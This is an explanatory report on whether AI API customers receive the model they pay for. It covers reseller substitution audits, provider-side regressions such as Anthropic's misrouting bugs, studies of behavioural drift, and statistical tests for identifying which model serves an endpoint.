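In September 2026 the Chinese lab DeepSeek announced a redirection unrelated to safety. It had just released V4.1 Flash, the smallest model in a new family, and planned to retire the older V4 Pro. In its release notice, DeepSeek (2026) told customers that from 14 September it would send every request for "deepseek-v4-pro" to V4.1 Flash, at Flash prices, until V4.1 Pro was ready. In an email to API users, which lionkor (2026) posted online in *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)*, the company said that V4.1 Flash had beaten V4 Pro on performance, cost, speed and time to complete tasks.

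Customers would have paid much less. Outside peak hours, a million input tokens that DeepSeek had not already stored cost 4.5 yuan on V4 Pro and 1 yuan on Flash, and a million output tokens cost 13.5 yuan and 4 yuan, according to *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The price of a request with 10,000 such input tokens and 1,000 output tokens would have fallen 76%, from 0.0585 to 0.014 yuan.

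DeepSeek nevertheless canceled the plan on 11 September, three days before it was due to take effect. According to the financial news outlet Yicai, it cited user demand and kept V4 Pro available at the same price (*DeepSeek：9月14日后将继续提供V4 Pro的API调用服务*, 2026). DeepSeek did not explain in the announcement what users had objected to. Some may have disagreed that Flash was better, and others may have needed the model they had tested their products on.

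A similar redirection did go ahead for DeepSeek's smaller models. When the company retired V4 Flash, it temporarily sent requests for that model to V4.1 Flash so that customers' programs would not break. DeepSeek announced the change, but a developer who missed the notice would have received answers from a new model under the old name, with no error.

### Shadow APIs

The labs themselves supplied much of the decisive evidence in these cases, in a log, a statement or a system card. Shadow APIs give customers little such evidence. Zhang and colleagues found 17 of these services in the code of 187 research papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of them, and only one of the 17 had a valid corporate registration. The researchers, most of them at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, therefore compared the services' answers with those from the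 official APIs.

The researchers tested three services between September and December 2025, choosing them because they were popular, publicly accessible and offered models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. They sent a set of questions to 24 endpoints (eight models at each service) and used software to find the known model whose answers matched most closely. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (46%) matched a model other than the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model, but their answers differed from the official ones by much more than expected.

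The eleven mismatches were:

| Model advertised | Closest match | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open model | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B, a small open model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | An earlier DeepSeek model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, the version without reasoning | 2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model | 2 |
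| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o, a larger model | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, a larger model | 1 |

Seven of the mismatches look like downgrades. In the other four, the endpoint matched a newer or larger model, which a reseller would have little reason to supply secretly. Those resellers may have set up their services carelessly, or the test may have confused closely related models. So although 45.83% of endpoints failed the identity test, the share that secretly served a worse model may be lower.

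False alarms are unlikely to explain most of the failures. The researchers ran the same test on six endpoints of their own, where they knew which model was answering. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. At a 3% false alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce 0.72 false alarms on average, far fewer than the 11 failures. But the honest endpoints in this trial covered only three models, so the error rate for other models could be higher.

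A second test checked whether each endpoint's answers to math and science questions came from the same distribution as the official API's. All 11 endpoints that had failed the identity test failed this one on at least one subject, and nine failed on both. Six of the 13 endpoints that had passed the identity test also failed on at least one subject. At the test's 5% significance level, one or two of those 13 would have failed by chance even if all of them had matched the official API. Several therefore evidently differed from it in some way, although they seemed to serve the right model.

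The evidence that an endpoint differs from the official model is stronger than the evidence of what replaced it. The two GPT-5 endpoints that matched GLM-4-9B scored only 2.22 and 7.78 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on competition mathematics. Zhang and colleagues note that a model as small as GLM should have done much worse. The test can only match an endpoint to models in its database, so the resellers may have been using a stronger model that was not in it.

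### The medical questions

The largest fall in accuracy, from 83.82% to about 37% on the medical exam questions, occurred on Gemini 2.5 Flash endpoints that passed the identity test. On a set of legal questions, the shadow APIs scored 40 to 43 percentage points lower than Google's.

The three services did almost equally badly on the medical questions, where between 49.57% and 49.65% of their answers agreed with Google's. Three unrelated substitutions would be unlikely to produce such similar figures. The services may have bought access from the same supplier, or handled one of the test's settings in the same unusual way. They may also have cut back the model's reasoning, as the researchers suggested. None of these explanations requires a different model, so the medical result is weak evidence of substitution, though strong evidence that customers received bad service.

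### What the resellers charged

Zhang and colleagues describe three pricing patterns. In "discount-substitution", the reseller charges the official price but appears to serve a cheap model. For example, an endpoint sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B. In "resale markup", the reseller adds a modest surcharge, as with the GPT-4o-mini endpoint that matched Qwen2.5-7B. In an "information premium", the reseller charges far more than the official price. One service charged about seven times Google's price for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and its endpoint matched Gemini 2.5 Flash.

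The Gemini example is better evidence of a very high price than of a downgrade, because Gemini 2.5 Flash is the newer model. The other two substitutions would be profitable if the matches were right, because small open models cost far less to run than the official models cost to buy.

The researchers did not contact the resellers, because a warning might have led them to change their services during the audit. The resellers have therefore not given their side. The results cover a few months in a market where sellers can change suppliers at any time, and the researchers do not extend them to the other 14 services. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time the study was written. Some other sellers have begun to display "model verification passed" badges, which are their own claims, and websites now offer to test resellers' endpoints.

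### Ten commercial gateways

A second group, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), reached similar conclusions with a different method in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*. They used a tool called GateScope to examine ten commercial gateways. They compiled 55 questions and collected answers from 24 models through the official APIs. The mathematics and science questions came from an existing competition and benchmark, and the rest covered recent events and geography. They then trained a classifier for each model to recognize its answers by features such as correctness, length, formatting and the number of reasoning steps.

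The researchers asked each gateway the same questions five times, which gave 275 answers per model. The table shows the share of answers that the classifiers attributed to the advertised model. Not every gateway offered every model.

| Model advertised | Official API | Best gateway | Worst gateway | Gateways at 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 95% | 47% | 4 of 10 |
| GPT-5 | 97% | 97% | 13% | 4 of 9 |
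| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 96% | 55% | 2 of 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 97% | 58% | 1 of 6 |

Because the classifiers judged each answer separately, the results can hint at partial substitution. Let b be the share of genuine answers that the classifier recognizes and s the share it recognizes at the gateway. If substitution caused the whole shortfall, and the classifier never mistook the substitute for the advertised model, the fraction of requests sent elsewhere would be

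f = 1 − s/b.

One gateway's answers matched GPT-5 48% of the time, compared with 97% for OpenAI's own API. By the formula, an estimated 51% of the gateway's requests (1 − 0.48/0.97) were served by something else. The worst gateway's answers matched 13% of the time, which gives an estimate of about 87%.

These estimates may be too high, because a gateway can change the answers without changing the model. The classifiers use an answer's length and format as well as its content, so a gateway that cut answers short or added its own instructions could make the real GPT-5 look like another model. Lin and colleagues therefore write that the gateways "may" be routing requests to different models. They found no disclosure of such practices in the gateways' documentation, pricing pages or policies.

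The researchers also told GPT-4o an identity and a preference, changed the preference partway through a 25-turn conversation, and checked three times whether the model remembered. Over five such conversations, the official API passed all 15 checks and one gateway passed six. That gateway also returned four different values of a code that OpenAI uses to identify the system behind an answer, while the official API returned one. The gateway may have switched models or dropped earlier parts of the conversation to save tokens.

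A correct bill did not always mean that a gateway served the model the customer requested. For GPT-4o, eight of the ten gateways charged exactly what their published prices and reported token counts implied, while one charged 7.6% too much and another 62.8% too much. The gateway that overcharged by 62.8% was among the more faithful in the identity test, with matches of 90% for GPT-4o, 92% for GPT-5 and 96% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gateway with the lowest matches for GPT-4o and GPT-5 billed GPT-4o correctly, at close to the official price. Lin and colleagues anonymized the gateways, so customers can't use the results to choose between them.

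## Can users tell from ordinary use that the model has changed?

Unlike the researchers who tested the resellers, most customers never collect hundreds of official answers to compare with the ones they receive. A customer who suspects a switch will usually ask the model its name, check the model name returned with the answer, or judge whether the answers have become worse. Asking the model is the least reliable of these checks.

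### Asking the model what it is

A language model can't inspect its weights or the server it runs on. When a user asks which model it is, it writes a likely answer, as it does for any other question. It will probably get the name right if its developer trained it on the answer or if the app puts the name in the system prompt. A request through an API may not include the name, which leaves the model with only its training data. Much of that data discusses older models, and older models wrote some of it.

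*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) describes models that give another model's name when asked directly what they are. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. *STEMMA* (2026) used prompts designed to make models misidentify themselves, and most of the false claims named companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Ordinary questions may cause fewer mistakes than these tests did.

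Users also ask a model for its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. If the model hasn't learned this date, its answer is a guess. The guess may be too early because people keep writing about events for years, so the training data contain relatively little about the last few months before the cutoff.

A dispute on the forum of Cursor, a programming tool, shows how a model's answers about its own identity can mislead. In *Are You Getting the Model You Paid For?*, a user selected Claude Sonnet 4.5 but got answers that pointed to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a knowledge cutoff of April 2024. Cursor's staff denied serving different models. Someone in the thread then asked Claude Haiku 4.5 the same question through Anthropic's own API, bypassing Cursor, and the reply also named Sonnet 3.5. A wrong name is evidence of a swap only if the genuine model is less likely than a substitute to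 give it, though this test doesn't prove that Cursor served the right model.

*How can I know what model I'm actually using?*, by Gismar, a user of Google's programming tool Antigravity, makes a better comparison. Gismar asked every Claude model on Antigravity's menu for its knowledge cutoff, and each answered April 2024. Sonnet 4.5 answered January 2025 in Anthropic's own tool. But the two tools probably give the model different system prompts, which can change the answer. A Google employee who repeated the test got early 2025 from Opus 4.6 and from Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning on, but April 2024 from Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off. The model had also told Gismar that the 2024 US election was past its cutoff, then given the correct electoral vote count. Unless Antigravity supplied the count, the stated cutoff was wrong, whichever model was answering.

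Gismar had two other pieces of evidence. The first was that Gemini 3 Flash had described a "Broker" inside Antigravity that matched menu choices to internal models, and had given an identifier that Gismar also found in the tool's network data. Gismar argued that a model could not invent the identifier, but it could have read it in the material that Antigravity sent with the request. The identifier also doesn't show which model it stands for. The second piece of evidence was a setting in Gismar's account data that appeared to deny access to Anthropic's models. Google denied any swapping but never explained the setting, and the dispute remained unresolved.

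Giving the correct name is equally weak evidence of a model's identity, because a dishonest reseller can use the system prompt to tell a cheap model to call itself GPT-5.

### The model name in the response

The model field is better evidence because the provider's software normally fills it in from the provider's own records. If the field shows a model the customer didn't choose, that is strong evidence of a switch, since a provider has little reason to report one that never happened. This is why the Codex subscriber's log was convincing. If the field shows the expected model, the customer still has to trust that the provider is honest and its records are accurate.

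Some OpenAI responses have also carried a system fingerprint, a code for the combination of model and software that produced the answer. A new code means that something in that combination has changed, but the change could be a routine software update. The provider writes this code too, and a reseller can copy one from a genuine response.

Behavior can change a great deal under a fixed model name. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) measured how strongly GPT-4o, acting as an evaluator, influenced another AI agent's preferences. The influence score averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026. In June, eight runs with the same procedure and the same dated model name, "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", all gave exactly zero. According to the paper, a silent model update is the only plausible explanation. A change in the serving software or in the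 format of GPT-4o's ratings might also produce these zeros.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared answers from the same fixed model version in June and August. The model reasoned before answering in 59% of trials in June and in every trial in August. One measure of bias halved while a related one stayed the same, so a customer who tracked only the second would have missed the change. The paper notes that no API setting lets customers fix the serving software along with the model version.

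### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

Users have complained about declining models since at least 2023, when many became convinced that GPT-4 had got worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by giving the same tasks to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both of which OpenAI offered through its API. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4.

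| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a number is prime (500 primes) | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| The same task with 500 primes and 500 composites | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Writing code that runs exactly as returned | 52% | 10% |
| The same code with any extra text removed | 52% | 70% |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Multi-step questions, answered by searching Wikipedia | 1.2% | 37.8% |

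The prime-number result in the top row appeared in the first version of the study and drew wide attention. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. They tested the models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Neither version usually did the divisions needed to check. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction, from 7.4% to 86.8% on the primes, probably also because its usual guess had changed.

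Chen and colleagues later added their own composite numbers, and GPT-4's score still fell by 33 points, about a third of the original drop. Their composites may have differed in difficulty from those of Narayanan and Kapoor, who had left out every number with a factor below 30. That excluded all even numbers, which a model can easily recognize as composite.

The code test had a similar problem. The June version put formatting marks around its code, so the code no longer ran as returned. With the extra text removed, the June version solved more of the 50 problems than the March version.

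Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability (what it can do) from its behavior (what it does in response to a particular prompt). Developers create most capabilities in pre-training, which takes months and costs so much that they don't repeat it for the same model. Afterward, they regularly adjust behavior through fine-tuning, which is much cheaper. A model's behavior can therefore change a lot while its capabilities remain.

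Another result from Chen and colleagues fits this explanation. They asked GPT-4 to count "happy numbers", which eventually reach 1 when repeatedly replaced by the sum of the squares of their digits. In March, GPT-4's accuracy was 27.0% when it answered directly and 83.6% when it was told to reason step by step. In June, the instruction made little difference, with accuracy of 32.0% without it and 35.2% with it.

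Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this distinction is little comfort to users. A developer whose program broke in June had a real problem even if a different prompt would have fixed it. But the study was not evidence for the popular theory that OpenAI was secretly saving on computation. It compared two versions that OpenAI had openly labeled as different. OpenAI denied the theory, and Zaharia confirmed that the researchers were not suggesting it.

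### Newer studies of drift

More recent studies have tracked models over weeks or months. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave one dated version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. The 6,930 answers averaged 0.63 out of 1, with no overall trend. But the scores rose and fell in cycles. These cycles accounted for about 20% of the variation in the ten-answer averages and spanned 0.139 points from top to bottom.

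Tschisgale and Wulff think the cycles reflect a daily rhythm that differs between weekdays and weekends, but they did not establish a cause. One possible cause is that the provider uses quantized copies of the model when its servers are busy. The evidence for a daily rhythm is indirect, because the strongest cycles near 24 hours lasted 21.0 and 30.9 hours. An ordinary user would not have noticed the cycles in a few answers, because individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, almost twice the cycles' full range.

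*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) runs about a hundred everyday tasks on leading models once a day, for under $50 in total. In the second half of August 2026, scores moved enough from day to day that GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 kept trading the top places, though chance may explain some of this. In an earlier trial run, from 20 to 28 July, results suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was getting worse, and on 29 July OpenAI disclosed on X that it had changed the model after release.

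A model's behavior under the same alias can change more drastically. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites two tests of ChatGPT-5 that Kirgis and colleagues ran two months apart, using the same alias both times. Over long conversations, the ratio between harmful and helpful behavior flipped from the first test to the second.

### Anthropic's misrouted requests in 2025

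In August 2025 Claude users began to complain about poor answers, and some suspected that Anthropic was cutting quality to cope with demand. Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Late in the month the complaints became more frequent and persistent, so it began to investigate and found three bugs. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) denies that the company ever lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

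From 5 August, the first bug sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for longer inputs. That share rose to the 16% peak at the end of the month. The second bug put stray characters into some of the output, such as Thai or Chinese characters in English answers. The third made the software more likely to choose a poor next token.

About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one request misrouted during this period. Even a low error rate can affect many people. For example, if each request had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, someone who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.992^45). The actual errors were clustered because Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that later requests in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first. Some users therefore had a run of bad answers while others had none, which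 helps explain why their reports conflicted.

The same model was also more reliable through some sellers than others. At most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers on Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, compared with less than 0.0004% of requests on Google's Vertex AI.

In a notice quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic initially told users that the longest-running bug had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That was true for most of the period, but it gave users little idea of how bad the worst hour was or how many people had encountered the bug.

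The users were right that quality had fallen but probably wrong about the cause. The evidence on the cause comes mostly from Anthropic, although the stray Thai characters also look more like a fault than an attempt to save money.

Tests run before and after a misrouting episode can miss it. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested how models choose products in early August and again in late September, and found no significant change in Claude Sonnet 4, although the worst of the misrouting happened between the two tests.

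### Claude Code in spring 2026

On 2 April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, posted a complaint about Claude Code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. She had used Claude to analyze the logs of 6,852 sessions, which contained 234,760 tool calls (actions such as opening or editing a file). *AI Shrinkflation* (2026) gives these figures from the analysis:

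| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Edits made without reading the file first | 6.2% | 33.7% |
| Median length of reasoning | About 2,200 characters | About 560 characters |

*Has Your AI Model Gotten Stupider?* reports that the estimated cost of her team's use at API prices rose from about $345 to $42,121 a month, and attributes the increase to repeated attempts at the same work. Giving Claude more work would also have raised the cost, so the increase is weaker evidence of a change in the model than the way Claude edited files.

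Laurenzo believed that Anthropic had begun to vary the amount of reasoning with server load and had hidden the reasoning so that nobody would notice. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied in *Issue*, a discussion of the complaint on Hacker News. He said that Anthropic had only stopped displaying the reasoning, and that its absence from saved logs had probably affected her analysis. This is a fair objection to the figures on reasoning length, but it doesn't affect the counts of files read and edited, which don't depend on seeing the reasoning.

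Cherny also confirmed two changes, the lower default effort and a setting introduced on 9 February that let Opus 4.6 determine how long it reasoned. The company told Axios (2026) that a shortage of computing power was not the reason for its changes.

Later in April, Anthropic traced users' complaints to three changes in its products:

| Change | In effect in 2026 | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
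| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write shorter replies | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic had lowered the default effort setting because Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen. Anthropic showed users how to raise the setting, but most kept the lower default.

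The bug came from a change meant to make resuming old sessions cheaper and faster. If a session had been idle for over an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the old reasoning once. Instead, it deleted all but the latest block of reasoning at every later turn. Claude kept working but had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so users found it forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also stopped Claude Code from reusing stored input, which Anthropic believes made customers reach their usage limits sooner.

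The third change was an instruction for Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested it internally for several weeks and found no harm. It discovered the 3% drop only when it ran a broader set of tests and removed lines of the system prompt one at a time.

Anthropic's explanation doesn't fully account for Laurenzo's figures. Two of the three changes began after 23 March, when her second period ended. The third, the lower default effort, overlaps with that period, but Laurenzo wrote that she had seen the problem with effort at its maximum and with Claude's control over its own reasoning time switched off. If she had used those settings throughout, neither of the changes that Cherny confirmed would explain the decline. One commenter suspected that her team's AI agents had written so much code so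 quickly that it had become hard to work on.

Another user reported that Claude worked as well as before once he raised the effort setting and switched off its control over reasoning time, though he used up his tokens 40% faster. This fits the explanation that the settings caused the decline. Several heavy users had noticed no decline, and another commenter pointed to a public tracker that had found none. People using Opus 4.6 in other companies' products also complained, including Peter_Jaeger in *Is Opus 4.6 broken?* on Cursor's forum. If the API was working normally, as Anthropic maintains, the three changes could not have affected those products.

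Even Anthropic could not reproduce the problems at first, either in its staff's own use or in its tests, partly because two unrelated experiments hid the bug. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the bug's cause, despite having full access to the code. It credited users who had sent feedback or posted reproducible examples. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" but that the models were not to blame.

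### Why worse answers don't identify the model

A provider can truthfully deny changing a model while its product gets worse. In 2024, Jason Clinton of Anthropic responded to complaints about Claude 3 by saying that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software, at the same temperature as at launch (quoted in Willison, 2024). His statement did not cover the system prompt or the conversation history that an app sends with each request, and both contributed to the problems in Claude Code two years later.

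The size of a change doesn't identify its cause either. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) asked several chatbots to score the same political actions repeatedly. After 25 days, the scores from Gemini, Claude Sonnet and two settings of Claude Opus had drifted by 0.46 to 0.62 points. Scores given on the same day differed by 0.38 points between the two Opus settings, and by 0.67 to 0.88 points between these chatbots and other models. A customer who saw a half-point shift could not have told whether the provider had changed a setting or the chatbot had drifted on its own. Mistral's scores drifted by a full point after a change to its system, more than the typical gap between two different models.

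Users can narrow down the cause by saving a few typical tasks, recording the date and settings, and repeating the tasks several times when they suspect a change. If raising the reasoning effort restores the old quality, a setting is the likely cause. If it doesn't, the provider may have changed the model, the serving software or the system prompt, and the user needs a trusted copy of the named model to compare against.

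## How can an auditor test which model is behind an API?

An auditor can send the same prompts to the suspect endpoint and to a reference endpoint, one trusted to serve the named model, and compare the answers. Requiring a word-for-word match doesn't work, even with randomness turned off. Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on their own machines and through several companies' APIs, always taking the top-scoring token. Across 100 prompts, the API outputs never exactly matched those from their own machines, probably because different chips and software round numbers differently. The auditor therefore has to decide whether the answers differ by more than they would if both endpoints served the named model.

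### The question as a hypothesis test

The auditor starts by assuming that the provider is honest. In the notation of Cai and colleagues, this assumption (the null hypothesis) is that the suspect and reference endpoints give each answer y to a prompt x with the same probability:

P_sus(y|x) = P_ref(y|x) for every prompt x in the audit.

The alternative hypothesis is that the two differ for at least one prompt. The auditor computes a single number from the answers, the test statistic, which tends to be larger the more the endpoints differ. The p-value is the probability that an honest endpoint would produce a statistic at least this large. If the p-value is below a threshold chosen in advance, usually 5%, the auditor rejects the assumption that the endpoint is honest and flags it.

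The false-alarm rate is the probability that a test flags an honest provider. The auditor sets this rate by choosing the threshold, as long as the test's assumptions hold. Power is the probability that the test flags a real substitution. It rises with the number of answers and with the difference between the models, and falls if the auditor chooses a stricter threshold.

A low false-alarm rate matters most when few providers cheat. Suppose 10 of 100 resellers substitute models, and an auditor uses a test that catches 80% of cheats and wrongly flags 5% of honest resellers. On average, the test flags eight cheats and 4.5 honest resellers, so more than a third of those flagged are honest. If the auditor repeats the test on the flagged endpoints with new answers, about 6.4 cheats and 0.2 honest resellers fail both times.

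When a test flags an endpoint, it shows only that the endpoint's answers differ from the reference model's. A hidden system prompt or a changed setting can also cause that difference. An endpoint that passes may still be serving a substitute that the test lacked the statistical power to detect, especially if the provider swaps the model for only some requests, which makes the difference smaller.

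### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, put the problem in this form and tested it on full-length answers. In their main simulations, the auditor used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia in one of five languages. The auditor collected an average of ten answers per prompt from each endpoint and calculated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

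MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)].

Here y and y′ are two reference answers to the same prompt, z and z′ are two suspect answers to it, E means the average over all such pairs, and k measures how similar two answers are. To compute k, the researchers counted the positions at which both answers have the same token, or the same character if the models divide text into tokens differently.

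Suppose two reference answers agree at 12 positions on average, two suspect answers agree at 14, and a reference answer and a suspect answer agree at 8. The MMD, before any scaling, is 12 + 14 − 2 × 8 = 10. If both endpoints served the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero.

To find out how large an MMD could arise by chance, the auditor can pool the answers to each prompt, split them randomly into two groups, and recalculate the MMD, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of these shuffles give an MMD at least as large as the original, the test flags the endpoint.

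The test's median power was 77.4% against quantized models and models with a watermark, a statistical pattern in the text that identifies its source. It detected almost every swap between different models, but its power was lower within the Llama family, at 75% for distinguishing Llama 3.1 8B from Llama 3.1 70B.

In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models, and flagged 11 whose answers differed from the original models'. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and the answers from its Llama 3 8B were about as far from the original model's as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were. Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed every test. Gao and colleagues disclose that one of them, Liang, co-founded Together AI, and they say the company did not see the results before publication. The results are now out of date because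 the companies have replaced both the models and much of the software.

The test can also flag harmless formatting differences, because one extra character at the start of an answer shifts every character after it. It is less reliable at detecting quantization than the median power suggests. When Cai and colleagues tried it on 8-bit copies of smaller models, its power stayed below 20%.

The same statistic works on much simpler answers. *AgentProv* (2026) applies it to a model's choice of software tool. Two answers to the same prompt get a similarity of 1 if the choice is the same and 0 otherwise, so formatting matters much less.

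### Tests that need the weights or a library

An auditor who has the model's weights can learn more from each answer. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) sent each of 100 ordinary prompts once to the suspect endpoint and 100 times to their own copy of the model. They then used their copy to score how surprising the tokens in every answer were, with a low score for a token that was the model's first choice at that point and a higher score for one that was its tenth or hundredth.

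If the suspect endpoint runs the same model, its answer to each prompt is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking of the 100 reference answers, so over many prompts its positions should spread evenly. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard check for even spread, flags the endpoint if the positions bunch up.

The rank-based test was usually more powerful than MMD in the researchers' experiments. It sends each ordinary-looking prompt only once, so a provider would find it hard to recognize as an audit. It is also less sensitive to formatting differences. Hugging Face's API left out the space at the start of answers from Mistral 7B. MMD flagged this endpoint in every trial, while the rank-based test flagged it in 19% of trials. When the researchers put the space back, MMD's rate fell to 21%.

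But none of the methods that Zhu and colleagues tried could reliably detect 8-bit copies of Gemma 2 9B or Mistral 7B. The rank-based test also needs the model's weights, so auditors can't use it on closed models such as Claude or GPT.

*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes a tool designed to help security testers identify which model an application uses, from a library of known ones. The tool sends eight carefully chosen questions and passes the answers to a trained classifier, which identified the correct model version out of 42 over 95% of the time.

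Some of the questions are about the model itself, such as when it was last updated. Even a false answer helps to identify the model, because false answers differ between models. The basic classifier can identify only models in its library. A second version can add new models, but only after someone collects answers from them. The CISPA researchers used the same kind of identification on shadow APIs, with the same limitation.

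### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), short for "knowledge boundary fingerprint", describes a test that needs only access to the official API. Most models know common facts, so their answers to easy questions are too similar to tell them apart. On very obscure questions, a model may give a different answer each time. The test uses questions between these extremes, which one model answers consistently but other models often answer differently. For example, when asked for the boiling point of the chemical hexamethyldisilazane, GPT-5.4 repeatedly answered 126 °C.

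An auditor can compare wrong answers as well as correct ones. If the official model always gives the same wrong number of chromosomes for some plant, an honest reseller's endpoint should give that number too. A different model is unlikely to give the same wrong number.

The auditor prepares and runs the test as follows:

1. The official model proposes little-known numerical facts in 15 fields, such as drug half-lives and the release years of programming languages.
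2. The auditor asks the official model about each fact several times under different settings and keeps only the questions it answers consistently. The auditor can also drop questions that a cheap model answers the same way.
3. The auditor asks the official model the remaining questions again and counts how often it disagrees with its earlier answers. From this count, the auditor calculates an upper bound p₀ on the honest disagreement rate, with 99% confidence.
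4. The auditor asks the suspect endpoint the same questions and counts its mismatches with the stored answers. Each field has its own tolerance, for example 3 °C for boiling points.

The test flags the endpoint if k mismatches in n usable answers would be too unlikely at the honest bound:

Pr(X ≥ k) < 0.05, where X ~ Binomial(n, p₀).

### A worked example

Suppose an auditor has 100 questions and an honest bound of 15%. These numbers are close to a real case, in which the official GPT-4.1-nano gave inconsistent answers to 7.3% of 109 questions, which led to a bound of 15.3%.

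At a disagreement rate of 15%, the auditor would expect 15 mismatches. The probability of 21 or more is 6.6%, which is not low enough to reject. The probability of 22 or more is 3.9%, so the test flags the endpoint at 22 mismatches.

The table shows how often an endpoint would reach 22, depending on its true disagreement rate.

| True rate of disagreement | Chance that the test flags the endpoint |
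|---|---|
| 7% | About 1 in a million |
| 15% | 3.9% |
| 20% | 35% |
| 25% | 79% |
| 30% | 97% |

The test is very unlikely to flag an endpoint that serves the advertised model and has a 7% mismatch rate, because the bound is well above that rate. With such a wide margin, however, the test would miss a substitute with a 20% mismatch rate about two times in three. Asking more questions lets the auditor narrow the margin and catch substitutes that are closer to the advertised model. These calculations assume that mismatches are independent, but Fang and colleagues send ten questions in each request, so one problem can affect several answers at once.

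### How well the knowledge test works

Fang and colleagues tried the test on every pairing of 16 commercial models. It caught all 155 swaps to a model in the same or a cheaper price tier, which are the swaps that could plausibly save a reseller money. It also caught 72 of the 85 swaps to a more expensive tier. Better models are harder to catch because they can often supply the same facts as the weaker model they replace.

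The test raised no false alarms on 16 honest endpoints in the main experiment or on 28 more in September 2026. These 44 results are encouraging, but they don't rule out a false-alarm rate of several percent. If the true rate were 6.6%, there would still be a 5% chance of no false alarms in 44 independent tests.

The researchers also ran rival methods on the 16 honest endpoints. LLMmap wrongly flagged five and MMD wrongly flagged one. The researchers had to adapt these methods to the task themselves, so the results may not show them at their best.

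An audit costs little once the questions are ready. Claude Opus 4.6, the most expensive of the original models to test, cost $0.24, and GPT-6 Astra cost $0.67. Preparing questions for six leading models cost $7.07 in total.

In a field audit of six reseller platforms, the test flagged 7 of 28 endpoints. If all 28 had served the advertised model, a 5% false-alarm rate would have produced 1.4 flags on average. Six of the seven flagged endpoints were sold as Claude models and the other as GLM-4.7, while GPT-5.4 passed on all six platforms. Across all eleven platforms the researchers examined, 12 of 42 endpoints were flagged.

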